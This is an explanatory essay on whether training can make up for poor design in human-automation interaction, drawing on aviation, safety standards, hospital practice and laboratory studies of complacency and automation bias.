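# Can training make up for poor design in human-automation interaction?

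## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Human-factors research is the study of how people and equipment work together. One branch of it, human-automation interaction, deals with people who share their work with machines and programs. In a recurring kind of mishap, an automated system that has long been reliable makes a mistake, and the person whose job is to catch the mistake misses it. The organisation can then try to change the person, usually by training, or change the equipment or the job. People in aviation have long asked how far training can replace the other changes, and hospitals now face the same question with AI tools.

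*Deciding with the machine*, a recent article on clinical judgment in nursing, describes a typical case. A novice on a hospital ward delays reporting that a patient is slowly getting worse because the alert system has flagged nothing. Suppose the system had been right about all of this nurse's earlier patients, and the hospital responds to the delay by sending its staff on a course about the software's limits. Whether such a course would have prevented the delay depends on what caused it. The nurse may not have known that the software could miss a decline. Or the nurse may have known but had six other patients to see, may have learned it on a course a year earlier and forgotten, or may not have wanted to wake a doctor over a patient the software had not flagged. A course addresses ignorance, but it is much less clear what it does about the other causes.

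Aviation faced the problem earlier. ICAO's *Operational Implications of Automation in Advanced Technology Flight Decks* (1992), a digest from the United Nations agency for civil aviation, discusses pilots who miss system faults. It mentions more or different training as a proposed remedy, but adds that consistent gains from training seem hard to achieve and that many people would look to the system's design. Airlines still had a practical reason to train crews. Harry Orlady, a retired airline captain, pointed out in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Advanced Cockpit Technology In the Real World* (1991) that once an airline has bought its equipment, the quality of the design becomes almost academic. Crews have to operate the equipment safely whatever its faults, and training makes that possible.

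### Terms

*Automation* means a machine or program doing a task, or part of one, that a person would otherwise do. An autopilot that holds an aircraft level is automation, and so is software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram.

*Supervisory control* is work in which a person watches an automated system and steps in when it fails, as a crew does while the autopilot flies. The engineer Thomas Sheridan, in *Automation*, divides the supervisor's work into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning from experience. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, also use the term in a stricter sense, for cases where the computer itself closes a control loop by measuring the state of the process, comparing it with a target and correcting the difference. An autopilot does this. A program that only suggests a diagnosis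 counts as supervisory control only in the broad sense, because nothing happens until a doctor acts.

A *design defect* is a feature of the equipment, display or task that makes error likely even for a competent, motivated user. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, gives an example. In 1985 the outer right engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. The autopilot compensated for the pull to the right until it reached its limit, and the aircraft then rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it. The crew technically had the information, because this kind of autopilot moves the control wheel as it corrects, but a slowly turning wheel is hard to notice. Norman observes that a human co-pilot would probably have remarked that the aircraft needed more and more correction. Design standards now address this lack of warning. *Automation*, a 2003 chapter of rules from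 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), requires designers to make automation failures "unambiguously obvious to the user".

Anyone who calls something a defect has to identify it from the equipment itself, before seeing the results of training. If "defect" meant whatever training had failed to fix, the claim that training cannot fix defects would be true by definition and therefore uninformative.

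Hart and Staveland defined *workload* as the burden on a person of reaching a given level of performance. An approach to a busy airport is a greater burden for a new pilot than for one who has flown it a hundred times. Workload depends on the person as well as the task, so training can lower it. Orlady likewise pointed out that a task that is very hard for a poorly trained person can be simple for a well-trained one. Someone who doubts that training can make up for poor design must therefore point to the workload that remains after good training, such as when one person has to look at two alarms at once.

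Two terms describe ways people rely too much on a machine. *Complacency* is checking an automated system less often than its real failure rate and the stakes warrant. *The VIBE-HI framework*, a paper on AI-written software in health care, describes an extreme form, in which a clinician uses code without ever inspecting it. A missed error does not by itself prove complacency, because someone who checks a very reliable system at a sensible rate will still miss a few failures. *Automation bias* is using an automated aid's output in place of one's own search for information, as when a radiologist adopts the software's rating of a mammogram without looking for the signs that would support it.

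Automation bias can lead to two errors. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it, as in the nurse's delay. A *commission error* is following an aid's advice when it is wrong, as when a doctor prescribes a drug the software recommends although the chart records an allergy to it. Definitions in current medical writing do not always cover both. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes automation bias as accepting automated recommendations while disregarding contradictory information, which fits commission errors better than omission errors because there is no recommendation to accept when the system is silent. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical AI, has a separate term, "AI Omission Trust", for the habit of treating the absence of an alert as reassurance.

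How often failures occur matters too. A *first failure* is the first error a user meets in a system that has so far been reliable. A *rare event* is a failure or hazard so infrequent that most operators never meet it outside training, such as the loss of every electronic display in a cockpit. A first failure need not be a rare event, since a fault that maintenance staff see every week is still a first failure for a novice who hasn't met it before.

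The remaining terms describe what happens after training. *Skill decay* is the loss of trained knowledge or skill over a period without use, as when a pilot returns after a long absence and fumbles with the flight guidance system. The *retention interval* is the time between the end of training, or the last practice, and the next test or use. *Transfer* is using what was learned in training in a different situation, as when a pilot handles a real engine failure with a drill learned in a simulator. Transfer can also do harm. ICAO warns about pilots who go back to an older aircraft and still expect it to level off automatically at the chosen altitude, which it may not do.

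### Four claims that people run together

Doubts about training as a remedy usually rest on one or more of these claims:

1. Training cannot remove the effects of some design defects and some workloads.
2. What training gives fades.
3. Practice differs from the real rare event.
4. Organisational pressure overrides individual preparation.

Skill fade and poor display design need to be distinguished because they call for different remedies. If the only problem is that skills fade, the remedy is more frequent training. If a display hides the failure, repeating the same course more often will do little, and the money would be better spent on improving the display.

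The claim about defects and workloads is the most ambitious, since "cannot" covers every possible training course. One failed course does not establish it, because that course may have been poor. An experiment could test the claim by giving one group good training on the defective equipment and another group a corrected design, with a realistic workload for both. If the trained group caught as many failures as the other group, training would have made up for the defect. "Cannot" also differs from "should not". Orlady wrote that training should not serve as a remedy for poor design, and one can accept that as a rule for engineers while believing that training often does serve as one.

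Fading can be measured by testing people on the day training ends and giving them the same test after a long retention interval without practice. If they do as well the second time, their training has not faded. Partial fading doesn't mean the training was useless, since a person who has lost half of what they gained from a course is still ahead of someone who never took it.

The subject of the claim about practice is harder to define, because a rehearsal differs from the real event in several ways at once. Trainees in a simulator know that something is about to go wrong, and they often know what. ICAO adds that some training devices accept only one sequence of responses at a given point, while the real system leaves the pilot much more freedom. It also distinguishes "surface" competence, which is enough for normal operation, from "real" competence, which holds up under high stress and workload.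 If trained people handled an unannounced and unfamiliar failure about as well as the one they had rehearsed, that would be evidence against the claim.

Organisational pressure can stop people from acting even when they know what to do. Norman recounts a commuter flight that crashed on Cape Cod in 1979. The first officer saw that the approach was too low and said so. The captain, who was also the president of the airline and had just hired the first officer, did not answer. He hardly ever answered such calls, and he often flew low. This time he was incapacitated, possibly already dead, and the first officer did not take over. Norman chose the case because no automation was involved, but it shows how rank can keep a trained person from acting. The claim would be weaker if people with the same preparation performed equally well in organisations that differed widely in staffing, time pressure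 and tolerance of dissent.

Organisations can also fail their staff earlier than that. Parasuraman and Riley use the word "abuse" for automation that designers and managers introduce without due regard for its effect on human performance. According to Orlady, airlines have strong economic reasons to give no more training than the rules require. A company that skimps on training has failed to prepare its staff rather than overridden their preparation, so its accidents are an argument for more training.

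### Kinds of training

"Training" covers at least five activities, and they have little in common beyond the name.

The least expensive kind of training is *being told about failures*, in which a briefing or manual explains that the system can err, and perhaps when. *Extended task practice* gives people more hours with the system working normally. This should make the manual part of the job easier, but if the automation never fails during those hours, trainees also gather more evidence that it never fails. In *experiencing failures in practice*, an instructor plants errors, and trainees have to find them or suffer the consequences. ICAO proposed something similar, replaying automation incidents in flight simulators. *Training in dividing attention* addresses how people split their looking and thinking between tasks, such as steering by hand and glancing at the gauges of an automated engine.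 A *refresher* is later practice or testing meant to restore or preserve a trained skill. Airlines call this recurrent training.

A result about one kind of training does not carry over to the others. If a warning lecture leaves users as trusting as before, a planted failure might still have changed their trust. If planted failures work, the slide presentation that a busy employer is more likely to buy may still be ineffective. The length of the training and its distance from the job also matter, so a conclusion about "training" is hard to use unless the kind is specified.

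### Reducing an error and eliminating it

Most of the disagreement about training depends on the difference between failing to eliminate an error and failing to reduce it. Common phrasings blur this difference. The influential review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) states that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions", which could mean either. *The VIBE-HI framework* refers to resistance to "simple training", which leaves open whether more complex training would work. The FAA standard is more careful, stating that early training may reduce commission errors among new users but is less likely to reduce omission errors or the errors of experts.

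Suppose untrained users miss 40 of every 100 errors that a system makes, and trained users miss 20. Training halves the misses but doesn't eliminate them. If each user meets ten such errors over a career, each with the same chance of being missed, the expected number of misses falls from four to two. The chance of missing at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^10, where p is the chance of missing any single error, and it falls only from about 99 per cent to about 89 per cent. Halving the misses may make the course worthwhile for a clerk checking invoices, but it does little to protect a crew that a single miss could kill.

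The opposite mistake is to conclude that there was no reduction because a study found none. A small experiment can fail to detect a large benefit, especially when it measures first failures, because each participant can have only one and so contributes a single hit or miss. With twenty people in each group, the rates above would give about eight misses against four, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

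### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can explain why an error should persist despite training, and predict where, but researchers need experiments to measure how large the effect is. Sheridan and Hennessy compare the settings in which researchers can study supervisory control. Laboratory tasks allow tight control but may leave out the condition that matters most in the real job. High-fidelity simulators let researchers cause overloads and failures, though they are expensive and their participants need a lot of preparation. Real operations include all the conditions of the job but allow almost no experimental control.

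Trials with AI tools fall somewhere between laboratory and workplace studies. *Augmentation or erosion* discusses one in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong. This design isolates the effect of bad advice very well, but it is a weaker guide to how people use a deployed tool, especially one that errs so rarely that its users stop expecting errors.

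Retention studies measure how quickly performance drops after training. The trainee usually knows the task is coming, so these studies show how well people remember a procedure but provide little evidence about whether they would notice when it is needed.

Accident investigations show how trained professionals respond to a real failure when their lives are at stake, which experiments cannot do. A single report of a trained crew making an error refutes the idea that training eliminates that error, but even many such reports cannot show that training fails to reduce it, because flights on which the crew caught the fault seldom leave a record. Norman found an exception in a file of voluntary reports. A flight engineer had noticed that a fuel tank was draining when it should not have been, while the autopilot quietly corrected for the growing imbalance.

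Audits and inquiries examine how many hours of practice the employer actually gave and what happened to people who raised concerns. They can establish that staff never received the preparation described on paper, or that managers made it useless. They can show only by inference what the same staff would have done with proper support.

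## Theory: why training is ranked below design

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) set out much of the theory. It looked at industrial plants where a computer controls the process and a human operator has to take over when something goes wrong. Bainbridge used "irony" to mean a result that is the opposite of what one would expect.

### How automation removes the practice it depends on

The argument starts with a designer who sees the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, whether or not they suit a person. Those tasks are monitoring the automatic system and taking over from it in abnormal conditions.

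Taking over from automation requires manual skill. An experienced operator moving a process to a new level, such as a higher temperature, makes few adjustments and the process settles quickly, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the process swings around the target. This skill deteriorates without use, especially the sense of how much to adjust and when, so someone who has spent years watching a computer may be inexperienced again. Inexperienced operators cannot easily tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault or from their own last adjustment, and their extra corrections add to their work. But operators usually take over because something is already wrong with the process, which is when they need more skill than average and a lighter workload.

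Diagnosing the fault requires knowledge, which has the same weakness. People retrieve knowledge efficiently when they use it often, and Bainbridge thought operators develop this knowledge only by using it and seeing whether it works. She expected operators who learned the theory in a classroom, without practical exercises, to understand and remember little of it. She also reported a worry that the automated plants of her day depended on supervisors who had once run the process by hand, and that later generations would not have that experience.

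An operator also needs a picture of what the process is doing and where it is heading. People who controlled a plant by hand might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to build this picture. Someone who takes over from a computer in an emergency has to act without it. A course cannot supply the picture, because it depends on the state of the process at the time. This is the best support in the paper for the claim that some failures are beyond training, since it would apply even to an operator whose skills had not faded. Training could at most teach the operator to keep the picture up to date while the computer is in control, which is itself a monitoring task.

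Bainbridge cites Norman Mackworth's studies of vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens. She concludes that even a highly motivated person cannot attend effectively to a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour, and that monitoring for unlikely faults is therefore humanly impossible. "Impossible" is too strong, because Mackworth's watchers missed more signals after the first half hour but still caught most of them. The decline does justify her advice to leave the watching to an automatic alarm that makes a sound. Someone must then notice when the alarm fails, and requiring operators to keep a written log does not ensure that, because people can write numbers down without taking them in.

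Checking is even harder when the computer makes complex decisions. If it decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, the operator cannot follow its reasoning in real time and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. And if the plant installed the computer because human judgment was not good enough, it is unclear why the operator's judgment should override the computer's when they disagree.

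Bainbridge treated fading skill as a reason to train more. She suggested that operators take hands-on control for a short period in each shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. Because unknown faults cannot be simulated, she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She called it perhaps "the final irony" that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. She ruled out a human response only for failures that unfold within seconds and without warning. In those cases, she argued, the plant must react automatically, and it should not be built if it cannot do so reliably and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

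### Retraining as a symptom

Norman agreed that crews lose touch with what their equipment is doing, but he blamed missing feedback rather than automation itself. He names four common repairs: a new automatic system, a new warning signal, retraining and a new procedure. Too often, he writes, such a repair "is really a sign of poor overall design", because an analysis of the whole system, including the crew, its social structure and its training, might have led to quite a different solution. By this reasoning, a manager who responds to a missed fault by adding an alarm makes the same mistake as one who orders more training. Norman leaves open the possibility that retraining is sometimes the right answer, but he does not estimate how often.

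Norman's account of learning suggests that poor feedback also weakens training. People form a mental model of a machine from the "system image", his term for the information they get from the machine, its surroundings and their instructions. A training course adds to the instructions, but afterwards the operator's understanding can improve only if the machine shows what it is doing and how it responds. If an autopilot silently corrects for a failing engine, the crew learns nothing from it, and uneventful flights leave their beliefs unchanged. If Norman is right, a design defect can both cause errors and slow the learning that would prevent them.

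Norman hoped instead for automation that gives continual, natural feedback, much as a talkative colleague does, but he admitted that nobody yet knew how to build it. He gave alarms as an example of poor feedback, since each instrument sounds its own buzzer at its own threshold and together they confuse the crew. Because nobody had designed a display that gave the feedback he wanted, an airline in 1989 had good reason to buy a training course.

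### The order of precedence

Safety engineers have turned the preference for design into a rule called the order of precedence, a list of remedies that designers work through from the top. The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E*, a standard on system safety, gives five "in order of decreasing effectiveness". A control console can serve as an example. Isaac and Lord, in *So what’s it doing now?*, a 2012 article on training for new technology in aviation, mention consoles on which the switch for amending flight information sits next to the button that shuts down the screen. Applied to that console, the five steps might be:

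1. Eliminate the hazard by choosing a different design, such as a console without a shutdown button.
2. Alter the design to make the mishap less likely or less severe, for instance by moving the button to the far end.
3. Add an engineered feature or safety device, such as a cover that the user has to lift.
4. Add a warning, such as a tone that sounds a few seconds before the screen goes dark.
5. Use signs, procedures, training and personal protective equipment (PPE). Here that would mean a label on the button and a lesson on looking before pressing.

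A designer moves down the list when the steps above are not feasible or leave too much risk. Under the standard, designers should also avoid relying on signs, procedures, training and PPE "as the only risk reduction method" for severe hazards. These include any hazard that could kill or permanently disable someone, put three people in hospital or cost $1 million. The quoted wording dates from 2012 and did not change in an amendment that GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards, dates to September 2023.

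Under the stricter 1993 version, the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882C*, control of such hazards "shall not rely solely on" warnings, cautions, procedures or training. A contractor who could not comply had to recommend an alternative to the officials in charge. The current text replaces "shall", which marks a requirement in a standard, with "should", which marks a recommendation, so it leaves more room for exceptions. Both versions allow training alongside other protection.

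MIL-STD-882E also separates reducing a risk from eliminating it. Its probability scale runs from "frequent" down to "eliminated", the level for a hazard that can no longer occur. The standard states that no amount of training or warning can bring a mishap to that level. Training could still move a mishap from "probable" to "remote", which would lower the risk rating from high to serious for a hazard that could kill someone.

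Hospitals use a similar ranking to decide what to do after a patient is harmed. Its categories originated at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, according to the *Action hierarchy tool* from the Betsy Lehman Center, a patient-safety agency in Massachusetts. The Canadian Medical Protective Association's *Action Hierarchy Tool* lists training among the "weaker actions", which depend more on people remembering to do the task correctly. Its example is a demonstration of how to operate medical equipment that is hard to use. Warnings are in the same group, although the military standard ranks them separately, above training. *Guidelines for Development of Strong Corrective Actions*, from the Joint Commission, an American body that accredits hospitals, calls for investigators to include at least one stronger or intermediate action for every root cause. It says weaker actions such as training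 are often necessary to establish proficiency, but unlikely to bring lasting improvement when used alone.

### Changing the machine and changing the person

Training ranks below design mainly because a design change acts on every use, while training has to work in each person every time. A cover over the shutdown button protects even a controller who is tired, new to the job or unaware of the problem, whereas a course protects only a controller who attended it, learned the lesson, still remembers it and thinks of it while reaching for the button. If each of those four conditions holds nine times in ten, independently of the others, the course works about 66 per cent of the time. Training is also lost when staff leave. AcqNotes' *System Safety Precedence*, a guide to US defence purchasing, lists human error as a weakness of warnings, and both human error and personnel turnover as weaknesses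 of procedures and training.

Isaac and Lord make the same point about cost. An organisation pays once to consider human factors in the design, but if training has to compensate for a bad design, "the price must be paid every day", and nobody can be sure that people will respond correctly in a crisis.

The contrast between design and training is less sharp in practice. Covers break and sensors drift, which is why the 1993 military standard called for periodic checks of safety devices. Unlike a cover, training goes with the person, so a controller who has learned to look before pressing can do so at the next console, even one with faults no engineer has noticed. A bad design change also affects every use as reliably as a good one.

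### When the work does not fit into the hour

A simple calculation can test the claim that training cannot make some workloads manageable. Suppose an alert system sends a clinician 40 alerts an hour and each takes two minutes to check properly, which adds up to 80 minutes of work every hour. If training cuts the time per alert by 20 per cent, to 96 seconds, the alerts still take 64 minutes. Even a highly motivated clinician could not check them all properly, especially since the clinician presumably also has patients to see.

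The training still cuts the number of unchecked alerts by three quarters, although it doesn't eliminate the overload. At two minutes per alert, the clinician can check 30 alerts an hour and leaves 10 unchecked. At 96 seconds, the clinician can check 37.5 and leaves 2.5. Over an eight-hour shift spent only on checking alerts, the number left unchecked falls from 80 to 20.

The result also depends on every alert needing the full procedure. If a course taught staff to recognise half of the alerts as harmless in 30 seconds each, the total would fall to 50 minutes. Whether that is safe depends on how reliably anyone can identify harmless alerts that quickly. Software that sent half as many alerts would cut the total to 40 minutes even with untrained staff, but its designers would also have to work out which alerts were safe to drop.

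Computer aid does not always reduce the operator's workload either. Bainbridge mentions a study by Arye Ephrath in which operators performed worse with computer aid, because they made the decisions anyway and checking the computer was extra work.

### What practice can make effortless

A gain of 20 per cent is modest, and research on skill shows that practice can do far more under the right conditions. In experiments published in 1977, the psychologists Walter Schneider and Richard Shiffrin had people search briefly displayed letters and digits for particular targets. In one condition, characters that served as targets never appeared as distractors. After long practice, people in this condition found their targets with little effort, and the number of characters they had to search hardly mattered. In the other condition, the same characters were targets on some trials and distractors on others,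 and extra characters kept making the search harder even after long practice.

A cockpit fire bell resembles the consistent condition because it always calls for the same first actions, which a crew can drill until they need little thought. A diagnostic alert that is right about one patient and wrong about the next resembles the varied condition, since the correct response depends on the rest of the chart. Practice may help clinicians read charts faster, but it cannot turn the decision into a reflex. Bainbridge made the related point that whether operators react by reflex or stop to think depends on how uncertain the situation is as well as on how much they have practised.

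She did see a use for drilled responses in failures that are fast but not instantaneous, where they can give operators more time. This requires operators to practise often on a realistic simulator and engineers to understand the possible failures well enough to cover every category. Design should make this practice more effective, because a display that gives each fault its own fixed signal makes the task more consistent.

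### When rarely checking is rational

The psychologist Neville Moray argued in papers written in the early 2000s, one of them with Toshiyuki Inagaki, that missing a failure does not prove an operator checked too rarely. An operator with several things to watch should look most often at those most likely to need attention, and only rarely at a highly reliable system, even if that means missing a few failures. Moray argued that a researcher must work out how often an ideal observer would check, and show that the operator checked less, before calling the operator complacent.

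Whether an operator should check an automated system every time depends heavily on how much harm a missed failure does. Suppose a check takes one minute and always reveals a failure, and the system fails once in 10,000 uses. If a missed failure takes 1,000 minutes to repair, skipping a check loses a tenth of a minute on average, so checking every time would be wasteful. If a missed failure does as much harm as losing 100,000 minutes, skipping a check loses the equivalent of ten minutes on average, so the operator should check every time.

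An operator who already checks at the right rate has no complacency for training to correct. A course that persuaded them to check more often would take time from tasks that need it more. To catch more failures, the employer would have to make each check quicker, through a better display or practice at checking, or hire someone to share the monitoring.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey replied to Moray in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They agreed that a charge of complacency needs a standard of comparison, and their definition of complacency included substandard monitoring with a visible effect on performance. But they argued that researchers had begun to meet Moray's demand by comparing the information people looked at with the information they needed to verify an aid's advice. These researchers had found that people looked at too little of it.

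Complete verification is the right standard when checking takes little effort and an error could be disastrous, but even an ideal observer with other urgent work might leave some advice unverified. Moray's objection therefore still applies to studies that count every incomplete check as a lapse. It is much weaker for studies where participants had time to check and knew that mistakes would have serious consequences.

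### Remedies that make the problem worse

The order of precedence assumes that a design change will work roughly as its designers intend. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, doubt this. They call a solution that makes a problem worse an "irony", and they find ironies in design, procedures and automation as well as in training. Designers, trainers and writers of procedures all rely on how they imagine the work is done, which always differs from how people do it. Staff keep the system running by adapting to the difference, and a remedy meant to suppress this adaptation can increase the need for it.

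They argue that breaking a procedural rule can be safer than following it when a situation arises that its writers never imagined. Automation accepts only the inputs its programmers foresaw and may ignore or misread anything else, so users have to respond within those limits. Training that holds people to exactly the prescribed performance leaves out the flexibility they will need when the prescription does not fit.

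Their example of design comes from a study by Richard Cook and David Woods of anaesthesia teams who received new equipment for monitoring patients during heart surgery. The teams needed a particular screen layout to follow rapid changes in blood pressure. Before each operation, technicians had to plug in the cables, label the channels, zero the sensors and call up the right window. The staff came to call the result the "normal" screen, although someone had to rebuild it every time. In this hospital, the design required the kind of work every day that Isaac and Lord's article associates with training.

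Hollnagel and Dekker also discuss the Boeing 737 MAX. Its makers added software to smooth out differences from earlier models and insisted that pilots moving from those models needed no new training. Pilots did not know that the software existed. Hollnagel and Dekker object that the pilots had too little preparation, so the case counts against using design as an excuse for not training people.

These examples show that a remedy's place in the ranking does not guarantee its result. Hollnagel and Dekker chose them to illustrate an argument and did not count successes and failures, so they do not show that design changes fail as often as courses do. The operating-room case could support the ranking, because designers who had watched the teams at work might have built the "normal" screen into the equipment.

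The theory also cannot be used to predict how large an effect will be. Bainbridge and Norman give reasons to expect operators to miss faults that the equipment hides, but their arguments are compatible with a training course that cuts the misses from 40 in 100 to 35 and with one that cuts them to 5. In addition to its ranking, MIL-STD-882E requires the people running a programme to estimate how much each possible remedy would reduce the risk from each hazard, and then to verify by analysis, inspection, demonstration or testing that the chosen remedy works.

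## Laboratory experiments on training against over-reliance

The best-known conclusions about training against over-reliance come from a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey. They wrote that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and "cannot be overcome with simple practice", and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. The evidence for these conclusions is a small number of laboratory experiments, each testing one kind of training for a few minutes or hours. Trained participants made fewer errors in some of them, and Manzey helped run the experiments that found the largest benefits.

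### Missing failures that are easy to see

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced "complacency"*, gave volunteers a simplified computer flight task. Participants kept a target centred with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks, while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. Occasionally the automation failed to correct one, and the participant had to notice and step in. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. Participants in the constant condition detected 33 per cent of the automation's failures, compared with 82 per cent in the variable condition.

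Other participants who had only the engines to watch caught nearly all the failures, so the gauges showed the failures clearly enough and people knew what to look for. The participants who missed failures were most likely looking at something else, and Moray objected that this may be a sensible way to treat one task among several. Teaching these participants to recognise a failed engine would have added little. To help them, training would have had to change where they looked and how often.

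The difference between the two conditions also shows that experience with the automation changes how people monitor it. Employers wouldn't buy an autopilot that periodically works badly, but an instructor can make the automation fail during training.

In *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) let the automation fail only once per session, because frequent failures are unrealistic. Fewer participants caught the failure when they also had other tasks to do, and fewer caught it late in the session than early. A late failure followed a longer run of correct performance, but participants were also more tired by then, so the experiment does not separate the effect of growing trust from that of fatigue.

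Professionals make the same errors. Galster and Parasuraman (2001) found that instrument-rated pilots detected fewer engine malfunctions when an automated system monitored the engines than when they did it themselves. In *Automation in future air traffic management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave experienced controllers an aid that predicted when two aircraft would come too close. When the aid failed to predict a conflict, fewer controllers noticed it than when they worked without the aid, and those who missed it had looked at the radar display less. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues observed omission and commission errors among pilots flying a simulator with electronic cockpit displays. Experience evidently does not eliminate such errors, but automation mostly works correctly on the job, so experience is a poor substitute for training that targets these errors.

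### Extra practice and practice in dividing attention

Singh and colleagues (2001) tested the simplest remedy by giving participants up to 60 minutes of extra practice, and found no reduction in complacency. This is unsurprising if people miss failures because they are looking elsewhere, since extra practice gives them no reason to check gauges that the automation already monitors.

Metzger and colleagues (2000), in *Effects of variable-priority training on automation-related complacency*, tested a way to train attention. In variable-priority training, the instructor tells trainees to favour one task for a while, then another, so that they learn to shift effort between tasks deliberately. The trained participants tended to monitor the automation better, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

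Attention training fits the 1993 results better than the other method because it addresses what went wrong when people had several tasks at once. However, a trend in one small experiment is too little evidence either to recommend the training or to conclude that it fails.

### Explaining the errors to users

Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, ran a series of experiments with Kathleen Mosier on a similar flight task. Participants tracked a moving target, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a point on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone. An automated aid announced these events and recommended a response. It sometimes missed an event, and sometimes told participants to respond to an event that had not happened. The researchers told everyone who used the aid that it could fail in both ways, but that the map and gauges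 were always right.

That knowledge gave little protection. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes an experiment with 80 students. Students with an automated aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that it failed to announce, while those without the aid missed 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six false instructions. They underestimated its reliability, guessing that it announced 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent, so a course designed to lower their opinion of its reliability would have made their estimate even less accurate.

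Skitka and colleagues (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, then tested whether more explicit instructions would help. The 144 students worked alone or in pairs, making 96 crews. One group of crews was told, as usual, that they could check the aid against the map and gauges. A second group was told that they must check every instruction from the aid. A third group was told the same, and also that people tend to rely too much on automated aids, that this leads to omission and commission errors, and that users can avoid these errors by monitoring the system without waiting for a prompt and verifying what the aid tells them. For half of the crews, the screen also added the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions.

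The explanation reduced commission errors by about a third compared with the usual instructions. Crews given the usual instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the six false instructions, crews ordered to check followed 3.31, and crews who heard the explanation followed 2.59. The order to check alone had no statistically reliable effect, and neither the word "Verify" nor a second crew member made a detectable difference.

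Omission errors did not fall detectably in any condition. Crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce.

The review's statement that training cannot prevent automation bias is compatible with this result only if "prevent" means "eliminate". A short briefing removed a third of the commission errors, a benefit that is clear from the original paper's abstract but not from the review's conclusion. Crews who heard the briefing still obeyed 43 per cent of the false instructions, which would be unacceptable in a cockpit.

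It is uncertain why the briefing helped with false instructions but not with events the aid missed. One plausible reason is that deciding whether to obey a false instruction gives people an occasion to remember the lesson. When the aid misses an event, nothing on the screen reminds them, and they have to keep checking the gauges unprompted while steering. The failure of the "Verify" label, a display change that helped less than the briefing, suggests that a reminder alone is not enough. The label appeared with both correct and false instructions, so it did not help participants tell which ones to doubt, and they may soon have stopped noticing it.

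Results from professional pilots are less encouraging. *Aircrews and automation bias* (Mosier and colleagues, 2001) reports an experiment with 48 pilots flying in two-person crews, which the 2010 review counts among those in which training and prompts to verify did not help. However, dividing 24 crews between several kinds of instruction leaves only a handful in each group, so a reduction of a third, like the one among the students, could easily go undetected. The experiment shows that trained professionals still made the errors after a briefing, but it gives a much poorer estimate of how far the briefing reduced them.

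In the earlier experiment with pilots, Mosier and colleagues tried to make some participants feel accountable by telling them they would have to justify their performance. This did not significantly change how many errors they made. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, regardless of group. Feeling responsible may reduce errors but be hard to instil with a few sentences before a flight, or careful pilots may both check more and describe themselves as accountable.

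### Practising with planted failures

At the Berlin Institute of Technology, Manzey and his colleagues asked whether people learn more from experiencing a failure than from being told about one. They used a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system in which valves leak or stick and sensors break. An automated aid raised an alarm when something went wrong, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Participants could check its diagnosis against readings such as tank levels and gas flows, but each reading was hidden until they clicked on it, and then appeared for ten seconds. This let the computer record which readings each person had opened before accepting a diagnosis.

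The laboratory published two training experiments in 2008. In one of them, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one who did not follow the procedure. The students spent a four-hour session learning to find and repair faults by hand. On another day they learned to use a diagnostic aid, and the experimenters warned all of them that it might fail and that they should cross-check it. The aid then worked perfectly throughout training for half of the students, but for the others it raised no alarm for two of the ten faults. After each 20-minute unit, the experimenters told this second group how well they had detected the faults, so that nobody overlooked the misses.

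The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth, handled the next two correctly and missed the thirteenth. It raised an alarm for the last fault but misdiagnosed it.

| Failure during the test | Warned only | Warned and trained with misses |
|---|---|---|
| First missed alarm (fault 10): omission errors | 80% | 18.2% |
| Second missed alarm (fault 13): omission errors | 22.2% | 18.2% |
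| Wrong diagnosis (fault 14): commission errors | about 74% | about 74% |

Training had a large benefit at the first missed alarm. The percentages are consistent with eight people out of ten in one group and two out of eleven in the other, a difference that would rarely arise by chance, even in groups this small. The trained students had also checked the system more often while the aid was silent, opening about 19 readings a minute compared with 14 in the other group.

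By the second missed alarm the groups performed equally well, because the students who had only heard the warning improved. They had now experienced a miss themselves, and seem to have learned about as much from it as the others had from the planted misses. This is a clear case of the first-failure effect, in which people are most vulnerable the first time reliable automation fails. Planted failures move that first experience into training, where it does no harm. This matters a great deal if a first miss on the job could kill someone, but if the damage would take only a few minutes to repair, an employer might let staff learn from it at work.

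The training did not help students detect the wrong diagnosis. About 74 per cent of them accepted it, with almost equal numbers in each group. By then the aid had twice failed to raise an alarm in the test, so even the students for whom it had worked perfectly in training knew that it could fail, but they did not conclude that its diagnoses might also be wrong.

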